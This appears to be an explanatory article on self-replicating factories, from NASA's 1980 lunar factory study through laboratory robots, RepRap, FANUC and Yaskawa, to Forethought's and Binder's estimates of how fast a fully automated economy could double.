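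*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) reports that the first study found 100 tons of hardware would be enough for only 80 percent closure, so 20 percent of every new factory would come from Earth. A factory with complete closure would therefore have to be heavier.

Metzger credits this to von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's paper, NASA's final report, and Freitas and Zachary's conference paper, but gives no page numbers. The last two describe a 100-ton seed designed for complete closure. The chapter on the factory, reprinted online as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, describes the factory as able to build more production machinery "unaided".

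The source of the 80 percent figure is unclear. It may be the NASA team's remark about a limit of 60 to 90 percent, but that remark was about other people's designs. Citing 80 percent as a finding of the 1980 study would be a mistake.

The same article also misstates the bootstrapping results, giving the fast case as 42 tons growing to 100,000 tons, while the 2013 paper has 41 tons growing to 40,000. Metzger may have confused the 100,000 with the number of robots. He then says the saving in launch mass is better than 20,000 to 1, but 100,000 divided by 42 is about 2,400, and the 2013 figures give slightly under 1,000.

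Metzger called the model simplistic and said its purpose was to motivate a larger study, which nobody had yet funded. He also warned that the model might prove "far too simplistic" without astronauts nearby to repair broken machines.

### Avoiding chips altogether

Other designers have tried to raise closure by choosing parts that are easier to make. In March 2004, Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University finished a six-month study of a lunar factory for NIAC, NASA's programme for speculative ideas. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the seed would weigh 5 to 10 tons and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use it to build a complete factory covering about a square kilometre.

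Chirikjian replaced the chips in the robots' control systems with electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much simpler to make. The factory would cast its parts in moulds and could use castings to make new moulds, so it wouldn't need the laser that the NASA team could not show how to build. An earlier version of the design, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, includes an electromagnetic gun that fires finished factories to distant parts of the Moon. Rockets would deliver only one section of the gun, and the factory would use it as a pattern for casting the others.

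The study began with the question of whether a factory could copy itself using only inputs from the lunar surface. The question in the final report was whether it could do so with "little input" from elsewhere, and the report concluded that this appeared feasible with technology expected in the following 10 to 40 years. Freitas and Merkle's account gives neither a closure percentage nor a replication time.

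Justin Lewis-Weber, a high school student in California, proposed a lunar factory for solar power satellites in 2016. Popular Science's *Solar Panels Grown On The Moon Could Power The Earth* reports that about 18 types of machine would each do one simple task, and that he would reduce 1,000 kinds of screw to five. Lewis-Weber put the cost at about $10 billion, most of it for research, after which each panel would be essentially free. The panels would be essentially free only if the factory imported almost nothing. With 96 percent closure, a million tons of satellites and machinery would need 40,000 tons from Earth.

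Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on this approach in more detail. Ellery says the factory needs a short list of materials, one main electrochemical process for extracting metals, a set of 3D printing methods and two key components, the electric motor and the vacuum tube. A motor can drive a digger, a printer or a robot arm. In a talk at NASA, Ellery proposed using both components for power too, with motors spinning flywheels to store energy and vacuum tubes converting heat into electricity. Each reuse shortens the list of parts the factory must be able to make.

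Ellery (2017), in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, lists lunar substitutes for the usual materials. Iron and steel replace aluminum and titanium in structures, silicones replace rubber and hydrocarbon oils, and nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy replaces copper in wires. Some of these substitutes have drawbacks. Nickel, for instance, conducts electricity only about a quarter as well as copper, so a motor wound with it would run hotter or have to be larger. The list also includes tungsten, which was not among the LMF's 18 elements. Some of the materials would have to come from metallic asteroids buried under the lunar surface.

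By 2017 Ellery's group had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles and made motor coils by photolithography. It had not yet combined them in a fully printed motor, and people still had to assemble the parts by hand. The group had not printed any electronics, although a circuit with two artificial neurons had steered a small rover around obstacles.

Ellery's *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes on the Moon, but not transistors. This contradicts both the LMF design and the bootstrapping plan, which need chips made from lunar silicon. To use fewer components, the tubes would form neural networks instead of a conventional processor, and the program would be stored in magnetic core memory, an old technology that holds each bit in a small magnetic ring.

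Vacuum tubes make matter closure easier but information closure harder, because the memory could weigh too much. If each bit were stored in a magnetic ring weighing a milligram, the 16 billion bits the LMF needed to operate would weigh 16 tons, and the 272 billion bits of its full description would weigh 272 tons. So the factory would have to work from far shorter instructions, import memory chips, or keep most of its instructions on Earth and receive them by radio.

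Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a 20-ton factory module that needs 2 megawatts of electricity, and claims that complete physical closure is possible if asteroid material supplements the lunar soil. As with the LMF, this claim is about materials, not parts. An earlier paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, sets aside practical problems such as lunar dust, for which Metzger and colleagues allowed 80 tons of construction equipment.

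In the 2017 paper, Ellery assumes that a generation takes six months and writes that one machine would become about a million within six years. If each machine built one copy per generation, there would be only 4,096 machines after those twelve generations. To approach a million, each machine has to build two copies per generation, as in Ellery's worked example. The total then triples every six months, which means it doubles in under four months.

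Power alone would not rule this out. Over six months, 2 megawatts would supply about 1,600 MJ for each kilogram of a 20-ton factory, or 800 MJ per kilogram if the factory built two copies. Both figures exceed the LMF's energy budget of 540 MJ per kilogram.

### High closure does not always save much

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein asked what a small spacecraft could achieve with current or near-term technology, accepting that some parts would have to come from Earth. Their probe weighs about 70 kg. It would collect material from asteroids, print mechanical parts from metal powder mixed with a binder, and assemble them with a robotic arm. It would carry a stock of the parts it could not make, and would stop copying itself when they ran out.

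They estimated that the probe could replicate 47 kg of its mass and would have to bring 23 kg for each copy, including chips, sensors, radios and solar cells. That is 67 percent closure, which they round to 70. Even 67 percent seems too high. The 47 kg includes all the mining and printing equipment, but they list the wiring and electrical components in that equipment as coming from Earth.

They also compare the replicating probe with an ordinary one, which would weigh only 25 kg because it would not need to mine or print anything. Most of what the replicating probe copies is the equipment it uses for copying. Each copy still needs 23 kg of imports, so copying saves just 2 kg of launch mass each time.

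The first replicating probe is 45 kg heavier than an ordinary one. If each copy saves 2 kg, it would take about 23 copies to make up the extra mass. Borgue and Hein give about 17 without showing the calculation. Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because at exactly 70 percent closure each copy would save 4 kg and the answer would be about 11. They calculate that the number would fall to 7 copies at 75 percent closure and 4 at 90 percent. These figures cover only launch costs, and a replicating probe would presumably cost more to develop.

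The table below compares these designs with the LMF. Their closure figures measure different things: the share of total mass for the 1993 facilities and the small probe, the share of electronics for the bootstrapping plan, and the availability of materials for Ellery's factory.

| Design | Mass | Closure | Imports | Replication or doubling time | Basis of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMF (1980) | 100-ton seed | 100% by design | None after the seed | 1 working year | Assumed |
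| Space manufacturing facilities (1993) | 58 tons | 90% | A tenth of each copy | 3 months | Assumed |
| Chirikjian's factory (2004) | 5–10-ton seed | No percentage; nearly complete | Little after the seed | Not given | – |
| Bootstrapping, fast case (2013) | 7.7-ton first set; 41 tons landed in all | Electronics: 0 rising to 100% | Electronics and robots, until the last generations | About 1 year per doubling | Derived from an assumed printing speed |
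| Bootstrapping, slow case (2013) | 12 tons landed in all | The same | The same | About 3–5 years per doubling | Derived from half that speed |
| Lewis-Weber's factory (2016) | Not given | No percentage; practically complete | Practically none after the seed | Not given | – |
| Small asteroid probe (2020) | 70 kg | 67%, rounded to 70% | Chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, wiring | Not given | – |
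| Ellery's factory (2017–2025) | 20 tons | 100% of materials | None, if asteroid metal is available | 6 months per generation | Assumed |

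## How close has anyone come to building a machine that copies itself?

Nobody has built any of the self-replicating factories described above. But laboratories have built small robots that assemble copies of themselves from finished modules, hobbyists have printers that make some of their own parts, and a few companies use robots to help build robots.

The NASA team's proposed research programme makes a convenient yardstick for these machines. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into four phases:

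| Phase | What people supply | What the system must make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A copy of a robot, which then makes another copy |
| B | More kinds of finished part | Copies and useful products |
| C | Metal ingots, bars and sheets | Copies and products, including all their parts and the machines that make the parts |
| D | Ores, minerals and soil | All of this, plus the metal stock and the machines that refine it |

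In Phase A, the team called the second round of copying the "Fertility Test". It checks whether the first robot has passed on the ability to make copies.

Phase C is much harder than the first two because of closure. Once a robot needs a lathe to make its parts, it also has to make the parts of the lathe. In Phase D it has to make furnaces and chemical plants as well, and the team expected this phase to be the hardest.

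*Realization*, a section of the final report by the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, describes the plan for the first demonstration. One robot would assemble a second from subassemblies such as circuit cards and arm joints. It would then copy its software onto a diskette, insert the diskette into the new robot's computer and press the start button. The second robot would then build a third. In a longer version, each robot would build two others, for a total of seven robots after two generations. The team estimated that the demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars.

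A suggested timeline for the whole programme ran for 20 years, longer than Frosch's estimate of about a decade. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team's *Conclusions and Recommendations* urged NASA to start immediately and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the 21st century. NASA did not fund the programme, so the missed dates are little evidence about whether the timetable was realistic.

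### Robots that assemble copies from modules

In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) describe what they believed was the first fully autonomous robot to copy itself. At Johns Hopkins University, they built a small LEGO vehicle with four modules: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors.

According to Freitas and Merkle, people first placed the modules for the copy at known positions on a surface two metres by three. The robot followed painted lines to a module, gripped it, carried it to the assembly spot and pushed it against the copy's controller. Magnets and shaped blocks held the pieces together. After three trips the copy was complete, and 20 seconds later it switched itself on and drove to the starting point to build another robot.

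Each copy took 135 seconds. In more than 20 trials the robot made a few slight gripping errors, which the team blamed on badly placed modules. The copies could make further copies, so the robot passed the Fertility Test. However, NASA's robot was supposed to copy its own program, and the published procedure for this robot has no such step. The program was presumably already in the controller module.

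*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes experiments at Cornell University with a set of cubes, each about 10 cm across. A diagonal cut divides each cube into two halves that can swivel against each other, and electromagnets on the faces hold neighbouring cubes together. A stack of cubes can therefore bend like an arm, pick up a loose cube and put it down somewhere else.

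Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that a stack of four cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes. The researchers put new cubes at feeding stations, and plates in the floor supplied power. Each cube already contained a microprocessor with the instructions for copying. The unfinished copy had to help build itself.

*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) presents a robot that can do more useful work. It was developed at MIT to build large structures from small lattice blocks, walking over the blocks as it builds. The robot has eight motorized modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. To make a copy, it stacks eight new modules that a person hands to it one at a time, and heaters melt solder on their faces to join them. When the copy becomes too tall for the first robot to reach the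 top, the copy bends to receive the next module.

Each solder joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so a robot's seven joints add about 42 minutes to the time needed to place the modules.

The two robots then worked together to build a beam strong enough to hold one of them. The system therefore meets parts of both Phase A and Phase B. But people had to wire up the copy's power supply, and a central computer planned the robots' movements and sent them commands over Wi-Fi. The demonstrations also ended with two robots, so the copy never underwent the Fertility Test.

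The robots were also unreliable. When Smith and colleagues made one walk back and forth along a beam, it failed 7.1 percent of the time, mainly because it could not detect a bad step. If that rate applies to each step, the robot has about a 48 percent chance of taking ten steps without failing. When the group published an earlier version in 2022, Gershenfeld told MIT News that a fully autonomous system able to build larger robots and plan its own work was still years away.

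### Does a two-minute copy mean a fast factory?

If the LEGO robot and all its descendants kept copying themselves every 135 seconds, there would be about 67 million robots within an hour. In practice, they would use up the modules on the table after a few copies. After that, the number of robots could grow only as fast as people made and laid out more modules.

The copying times for these robots cover only the last step of production. Before the MIT robot starts work, companies have made the motors, circuit boards and microcontrollers, and others have refined the copper and silicon in them. Counting that work would make the replication time far longer, but it would also make the "machine" far larger, because it would have to include the suppliers' factories.

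The LMF's mass and power budgets show how much equipment the earlier steps need. Even at the top of the team's range, assembly robots account for only about 1 percent of the seed's mass and nominal power. The chemical plant, which a robot supplied with modules does not need, weighs at least 13 times as much as the assembly robots. The team may have underestimated assembly, though, since robots account for more than a third of the industry's mass in the fast case of Metzger's bootstrapping plan.

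The laboratory robots do provide some evidence about the speed of assembly. The LEGO robot takes about 45 seconds to fetch and attach each module. At that pace, a single robot could assemble the LMF's million parts in about 17 months. Industrial robots can be faster. A post by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, estimates that a two-armed Motoman robot in a video takes about 12 seconds to fit each major part. At that pace, a million parts would take four and a half months. The LMF would have several assembly robots, so handling speed alone would not prevent it from copying itself in a year.

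But most of those million parts would be much harder to fit than a LEGO module with magnets. The NASA team planned for robots to move on from the first demonstration to assembling the circuit cards and arm joints from chips, motors, bearings and gears, and only then to building the machines that make such parts.

Researchers have taken small steps toward a machine that copies itself. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembles its copy from six modules instead of four, and argued for using many simple parts rather than a few complex ones. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier machine that Matthew Moses built from 16 kinds of snap-together part. It could build most of a copy, but its frame was not stiff enough and it needed help to finish.

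Jones and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet made a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help. Nine years later, Moses and Chirikjian (2020), in *Robotic Self-Replication*, were still reviewing the principles needed to make one.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer invented at the University of Bath, makes parts for another printer and leaves all the assembly to people, which is the opposite of the laboratory robots' approach. The project therefore attempts some of Phase C without having completed Phase A.

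Bowyer reasoned that machines can make accurate parts tirelessly but are bad at manipulating objects in ways that a small child finds easy. He expected people to assemble new printers because a printer could also make useful goods for them, much as bees pollinate flowers in return for nectar. The project rejected printing methods that use lasers, partly because a printer probably couldn't make a laser.

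In May 2008, a RepRap printer assembled from parts that another RepRap had printed made its first part, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. The new printer worked as well as its parent. To make each new printer accurate, people still have to adjust it with measuring tools that it cannot make.

According to Jones and colleagues, RepRap prints 48 percent of its parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those make up 73 percent of all the parts in the machine, so the printed share of the total is only 13 percent.

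The printed share by mass can be estimated from the volume of the printed parts and the density of the plastic, about 1.24 grams per millilitre. The following table gives the results for the first two versions, Darwin and Mendel. The lower mass shares and printing times assume the usual small air gaps inside the parts, and the higher ones assume solid plastic.

| | Darwin | Mendel |
|---|---|---|
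| Weight | 14 kg | 7 kg |
| Volume of printed parts | 1.20 litres | 1.11 litres |
| Printed share by mass (estimated) | 8–11% | 16–20% |
| Time to print one set (estimated) | 63–80 hours | 58–74 hours |
| Cost of materials | €500 | €350 |

Printed parts make up almost twice as large a share of Mendel's mass as of Darwin's. Mendel contains slightly less printed plastic, but the share rose because the rest of the machine became much lighter.

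Builders had to buy everything else, including steel rods, fasteners, drive belts, bearings, motors, electronics, the heated nozzle, a power supply and the plastic filament. The designers chose parts that were cheap and available worldwide so that having to buy them would not stop people from building printers. This makes RepRap easier to spread, but it doesn't show that a factory could manage without suppliers.

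Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, thought design changes could soon raise the share of its own parts that the printer could make, by count, from 48 to 67 percent. Three new print heads, for resin, flexible plastic and a metal alloy that conducts electricity, might raise it to 94 percent. The remaining parts would include motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics, which Sells did not expect the printer to make until the far future. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70 percent on its website and said future versions would print their own circuits, but not their chips.

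In another post, the Foresight Institute describes RepRap as about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, since it makes about half its parts and making parts is about half the problem. This estimate is generous because the parts RepRap makes are plastic brackets and similar pieces, which are far easier to make than motors or chips.

RepRap is still useful evidence because thousands of people built the printers and the project tried to count them. There were four at the start of 2008 and about 4,500 two and a half years later. The number doubled about every three months, even though a printer could make a set of parts for another in about three days.

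Someone had to want each new printer, buy the missing parts and assemble it, which evidently took much longer than the printing. The count also includes machines that cannot make many of their own parts, such as printers that companies made by laser cutting. So the three-month doubling time measures how fast an attractive new product spread with the help of existing industry. A factory that had to make its own motors and steel rods might not grow that fast.

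### From ore to cars with people

Ford's River Rouge complex started from ore, as Phase D requires, but it made cars instead of copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a hundred miles of railway inside the complex, connecting the plants that made iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. The site also produced submarine chasers for the US Navy, as well as tractors.

But River Rouge covered about 400 times the area of the LMF's seed and relied on human workers, more than 100,000 of them at its peak in the 1930s.

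By the early 1980s, some factories needed far fewer people for certain kinds of work. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a newspaper report from 1981, describes a Yamazaki plant that made machine tools with six people on each of two shifts, where a conventional factory would have needed 250 per shift. At night the plant ran with nobody on the premises.

Yamazaki's use of machine tools to cut parts for other machine tools comes close to an important part of Phase C. But a lathe also needs motors, bearings and electronic controls, and Yamazaki presumably bought many of these from other companies. People also had to design the products, plan the work and prepare the machines for the night.

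### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and factory controls, planned in 1980 to make robots in a factory that would run almost unattended. Soon afterwards, its $45 million plant near Mount Fuji was producing 350 robots a month with the help of 30 robots. The plant ran around the clock, but most of the staff worked only eight hours a day, and one employee watched the machines on video the rest of the time.

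At that rate, the plant took two and a half days to produce as many robots as it used. This figure is even less informative than the LEGO robot's 135 seconds, because FANUC's human staff did some of the work and its robots could not make the machine tools, the building or all the components. Making 30 robots is also a much smaller job than making another robot factory.

FANUC automated some of the harder steps. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reports that a new factory used many robots to assemble motors, which RepRap cannot print. A few years later, visitors could still see robots working through the night in the dark, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987).

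The level of automation still varies by product. On its website, FANUC describes a completely automated line for servo amplifiers, the electronic units that drive a robot's motors. Robots mount the circuit boards and cooling fans in their cases and test the finished units. At its robot factories, machines carry assembled robots to a test area and check them by running them continuously. But at the factory that makes ROBODRILL machine tools, people work beside robots to assemble the spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutting tools.

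Industrial Automation India's *FANUC production lines can run unattended for weeks* reports that several lines can do this. A line can work alone for that long if people stock it with parts beforehand and come back to maintain it, but a self-replicating factory would have to do the stocking and maintenance itself.

FANUC also still depends on its suppliers. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly orders rose 37 percent in a year to a record 281.9 billion yen, while higher costs and supply bottlenecks weighed on its profits. If its robots could make everything that goes into a robot, FANUC could respond to such a rise in orders partly by building more robots for its own factories.

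NASA's Replicating Systems Concepts Team expected robots building robots to start a self-reinforcing process. Cheaper robots would make more automation worthwhile, which would increase demand for robots and make them cheaper still. The team compared this with using computers to design better computers. Robots have helped build robots for more than 40 years, yet Epoch AI estimates that robot production takes about three years to double on average. This is probably because robots have replaced only part of the labour needed to make a robot. For production to double much faster, they would have to replace most of the remaining labour, including the work done at suppliers.

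Newer robots can do tasks that are difficult to program in advance. *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (Fukuoka Now, September 2026) reported that the Japanese company Yaskawa was using robots equipped with AI to assemble others of the same kind, in a factory that had been in full operation since July. The robots can plan their actions from broad instructions rather than only following fixed movements. They can also try again when they fail to fasten a screw, which has raised their success rate from 99 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

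The improvement matters more as a machine becomes more complicated. If a robot has 100 screws and each attempt is independent, a 99 percent success rate gives a 37 percent chance of fastening them all, while a 99.9 percent rate gives about a 90 percent chance. But if each of the LMF's million parts needed one such operation, a 99.9 percent success rate would leave about 1,000 faults in every copy. The factory would have to find and repair them without people, or the copy might not work well enough to build the next one.

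## How fast could a whole automated economy copy itself?

All the designs described so far start small, so their designers have to show that a few tons of machinery could make all its own parts. Recent forecasters avoid this problem by starting with existing industry, which already makes nearly all its own equipment with the help of human workers. They suppose that AI and robots could do all the workers' jobs, and ask how fast the machines could then multiply.

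To estimate how fast a whole automated economy could copy itself, forecasters need to know how much equipment each industry uses, how much it produces with that equipment, and how fast the equipment wears out. Governments collect these figures, so forecasters can calculate a doubling time from data, whereas the NASA team assumed its one-year copying time.

### The von Neumann growth rate

An economy can consume what it produces or use it to build more equipment. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it can expand when it reinvests all its net output. It is named after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it and also imagined the kinematic machine.

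The simplest case has only one kind of capital. Suppose $100 of machines can make $50 of new machines a year, after paying for materials, while wear destroys $5 of the old ones. The stock then grows by 45 percent a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years. If new machines started work only at the end of the year, the doubling time would be about 1.9 years.

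In an automated economy, the robots and computers that replace workers count as part of the capital that has to be copied.

### Two quick estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar calculation for American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (A note in the paper mistakenly gives these figures in billions.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much capital as it has.

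This figure leaves out compounding, which shortens the doubling time, and wear, which lengthens it. A yield of 48 percent a year, less 5 percent for wear, gives a doubling time of 1.6 years. With 10 percent wear, it is 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year doubling time. The extra cost of building complex factories quickly would lengthen it, as would the cost of labour, which the calculation ignores, but automated factories could shorten it by running day and night. They also think that very capable AI managers might cut it by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is roughly a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the AI managers, and depends on how much better they would run a factory than people do.

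They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The note misprints the formula as the wage divided by the cost, but the calculation divides the cost by the wage.

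Davidson and Hadshar recognize that five months is too short for a doubling time. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over many years. But doubling the number of robots in one year requires building a whole new factory within that year. They therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. Their summary gives about a year, although the appendix ends with an estimate of a few years.

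Both estimates leave out most of the suppliers. The value that manufacturing produces excludes what it buys from other industries, so the $5.4 trillion does not include the power stations, mines and railways that serve the factories. If the factories double, most of these have to double too.

### Counting the suppliers

An example with two industries shows how much suppliers can slow growth. Suppose a machine factory needs $1 of machines as capital for every $1 of new machines it makes each year. If 5 percent of its machines wear out each year, the factory by itself could grow by 95 percent a year and double in about nine months. But each dollar of its output also uses up 50 cents of steel, and a steelworks needs $2 of machines for every $1 of steel it makes each year. Making $1 of new machines a year therefore takes $2 of machines in total, half of them in the steelworks. The growth rate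 falls to 45 percent and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years.

Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the same calculation for 398 industries. The government tables of purchases between industries are called input-output tables. In a closed economy where nobody consumes anything, the outputs of all the industries have to satisfy:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a machine. B gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and D gives the part of that capital it has to replace each year. The growth rate is g. The equation requires everything the economy makes to go into other products, replacements or additional capital.

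Only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate, balances these equations with every industry producing something. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate. In the two-industry example, that mix has half the machines in the steelworks.

The figures for purchases come from the 2017 tables, and those for capital come from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power stations because private industry depends on them. This raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

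Binder also includes robots and computing as industries. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost all the time. For computing, the post uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of a data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The plausible range around Carlsmith's figure spans a factor of 10,000.

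### Doubling in about a year

This table gives Binder's growth rates per year, with the doubling time in brackets. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
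| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| New equipment waits one month before use, and new buildings six | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| People consume a little under half of net output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could maintain machines faster than people do but could not eliminate all stoppages. With full reinvestment, the economy would then double every 9 to 14 months.

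Binder compared the United States with other rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries and assuming free labour, and found broadly similar growth rates. The rate was 0.39 in Germany, 0.54 in the United States and 0.68 in France, which means doubling times of 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0 years. Ireland's rate was 1.14, but only because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere.

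Most of what an automated economy has to copy is machinery, buildings and power supply, and robots are only a small part. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy that builds it still takes about a year to double. If plants kept running as they do now, even free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61.

This weakens another argument in the Forethought note, that growth will accelerate as robots get cheaper. In the American economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots and other machines followed the same pattern, the growth rate would double after three doublings. But cheaper robots alone would make little difference, so the power stations and factories would have to get cheaper at a similar pace.

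Very expensive robots and computing would slow growth more. In Part 1, a tenfold increase in their cost cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, although Binder's essay says such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The computing estimate is so uncertain that costs could be even higher at first, but the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

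### Construction delays

Delays are more expensive in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, steel that sits in an unfinished building for a year could have become twice as much capital elsewhere. Binder's calculation therefore counts that steel at twice its price. Slower growth makes the same delay less costly, so the calculation has to be repeated until the growth rate and the cost of delay are consistent.

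Materials wait an average of about half the construction time, since the first are there for the whole project and the last go in just before the building opens. The six-month wait in the table therefore corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months.

Epoch AI gives longer construction times for factories built by people, usually 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. If construction took two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.66 to 0.59, assuming plants run around the clock and mining costs stay the same. Even if it took four years, the rate would be 0.48, which means doubling in about 17 months. The effect is limited because structures make up only about half of the capital, and equipment arrives much sooner.

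### Consumption and clean energy

Binder's essay calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This figure appears to leave out the delays. Halving reinvestment roughly doubles the doubling time, so 20 months implies 10 months with full reinvestment, which matches the table's rows before delays and higher mining costs are added. With both included, the doubling time is about 28 months.

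Giving up fossil fuels slows growth more than the table suggests. The doubled capital for mining, oil and gas is supposed to cover this change as well as poorer ores, and it lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. But when Part 1 models a fully electric economy directly, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, at the prices expected for 2030. At 2023 prices, the rate with solar and batteries is 0.37, a doubling time of nearly two years.

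None of these electric cases includes construction delays. Adding the delays from the table to the 2030 solar case gives a rate of roughly 0.40, so the economy would double in about 1.7 years with full reinvestment and 3.5 years with half reinvested. The solar case also includes only four hours of battery storage, which would not keep a factory running through the night. A real grid would need more storage or other sources of power, and more transmission lines.

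### Why the first doubling takes several years

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The United States is far from that mix. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of its output to 17 percent, construction from about 5 percent to 20 percent, and basic metals from less than 1 percent to nearly 7 percent.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast today's economy could change while keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and their output can go straight into growth. Energy grows most slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

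If plants run around the clock, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. It doubles again 1.4 years later, and a third time 1.1 years after that. If plants run as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. With plants running around the clock but realistic construction delays, it takes about four years. If the economy also reinvests no more than 30 percent of its output and capital goes unused for its first year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

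The size of the initial investment has little effect on how long an automated industry takes to match the existing economy. In a simpler model, the existing economy invests a fixed share of its output each year in a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. With 13 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on physical capital, the automated industry matches the old economy in about five years. With 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. The second share is 130 times smaller, but an industry that doubles about once a year makes up that difference in about seven years.

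However, Part 2 assumes that a planner who knows the best path in advance makes every investment decision. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity, and some would build the wrong things. Binder acknowledges that this could slow growth in the early years, but points out that industry may already have shifted towards automation by then. The calculation also starts once AI and robots can do all the work, so it excludes the time needed to develop them.

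Epoch AI's estimates provide a partial check. The estimates assume that demand for robots suddenly soars while people still run the factories. Three years later, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million seems plausible. Binder's economy has 20 million robots after about four years, which would require production near the top of the plausible range.

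Wartime production also shows that particular industries can grow this fast. American fighter plane production rose 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But manufacturers did this partly by converting car factories, which supports Binder's finding that small industries can expand quickly by drawing on larger ones. The wartime growth is therefore weaker evidence of how fast the whole economy could double.

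### Do average figures describe the next factory?

These estimates use the average cost and output of existing factories, but growth depends on the cost and output of the next factory, which could be higher or lower.

One likely bias makes growth look too fast. Part 1 measures equipment at its current net value, which falls as the equipment ages. A machine that has lost 40 percent of its value may still work at full speed, but anyone building a new factory has to pay full price. In the one-sector example, used machines like this worth $100 would cost $167 new. Their $50 of output is 30 percent of that new cost, which raises the doubling time from 1.5 years to between two and three. The bias disappears if machines lose output as quickly as they lose value, which is probably true of only some machines.

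On the other hand, new factories can use better methods than the average old factory does. Binder also argues that companies designed the methods of 2017 around human workers and their wages. A factory without people needs no car park or canteen, for example, and engineers could redesign its processes for robots. Binder expects this to make growth considerably faster.

An essential product can also have too little dollar value to noticeably affect the average, just as vitamin parts barely affect closure by mass. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, and so assumes that domestic industry could make everything the country now imports, by American methods. That is reasonable if the calculation represents the whole industrial world, but a single country might lack some of the machines it would need to begin.

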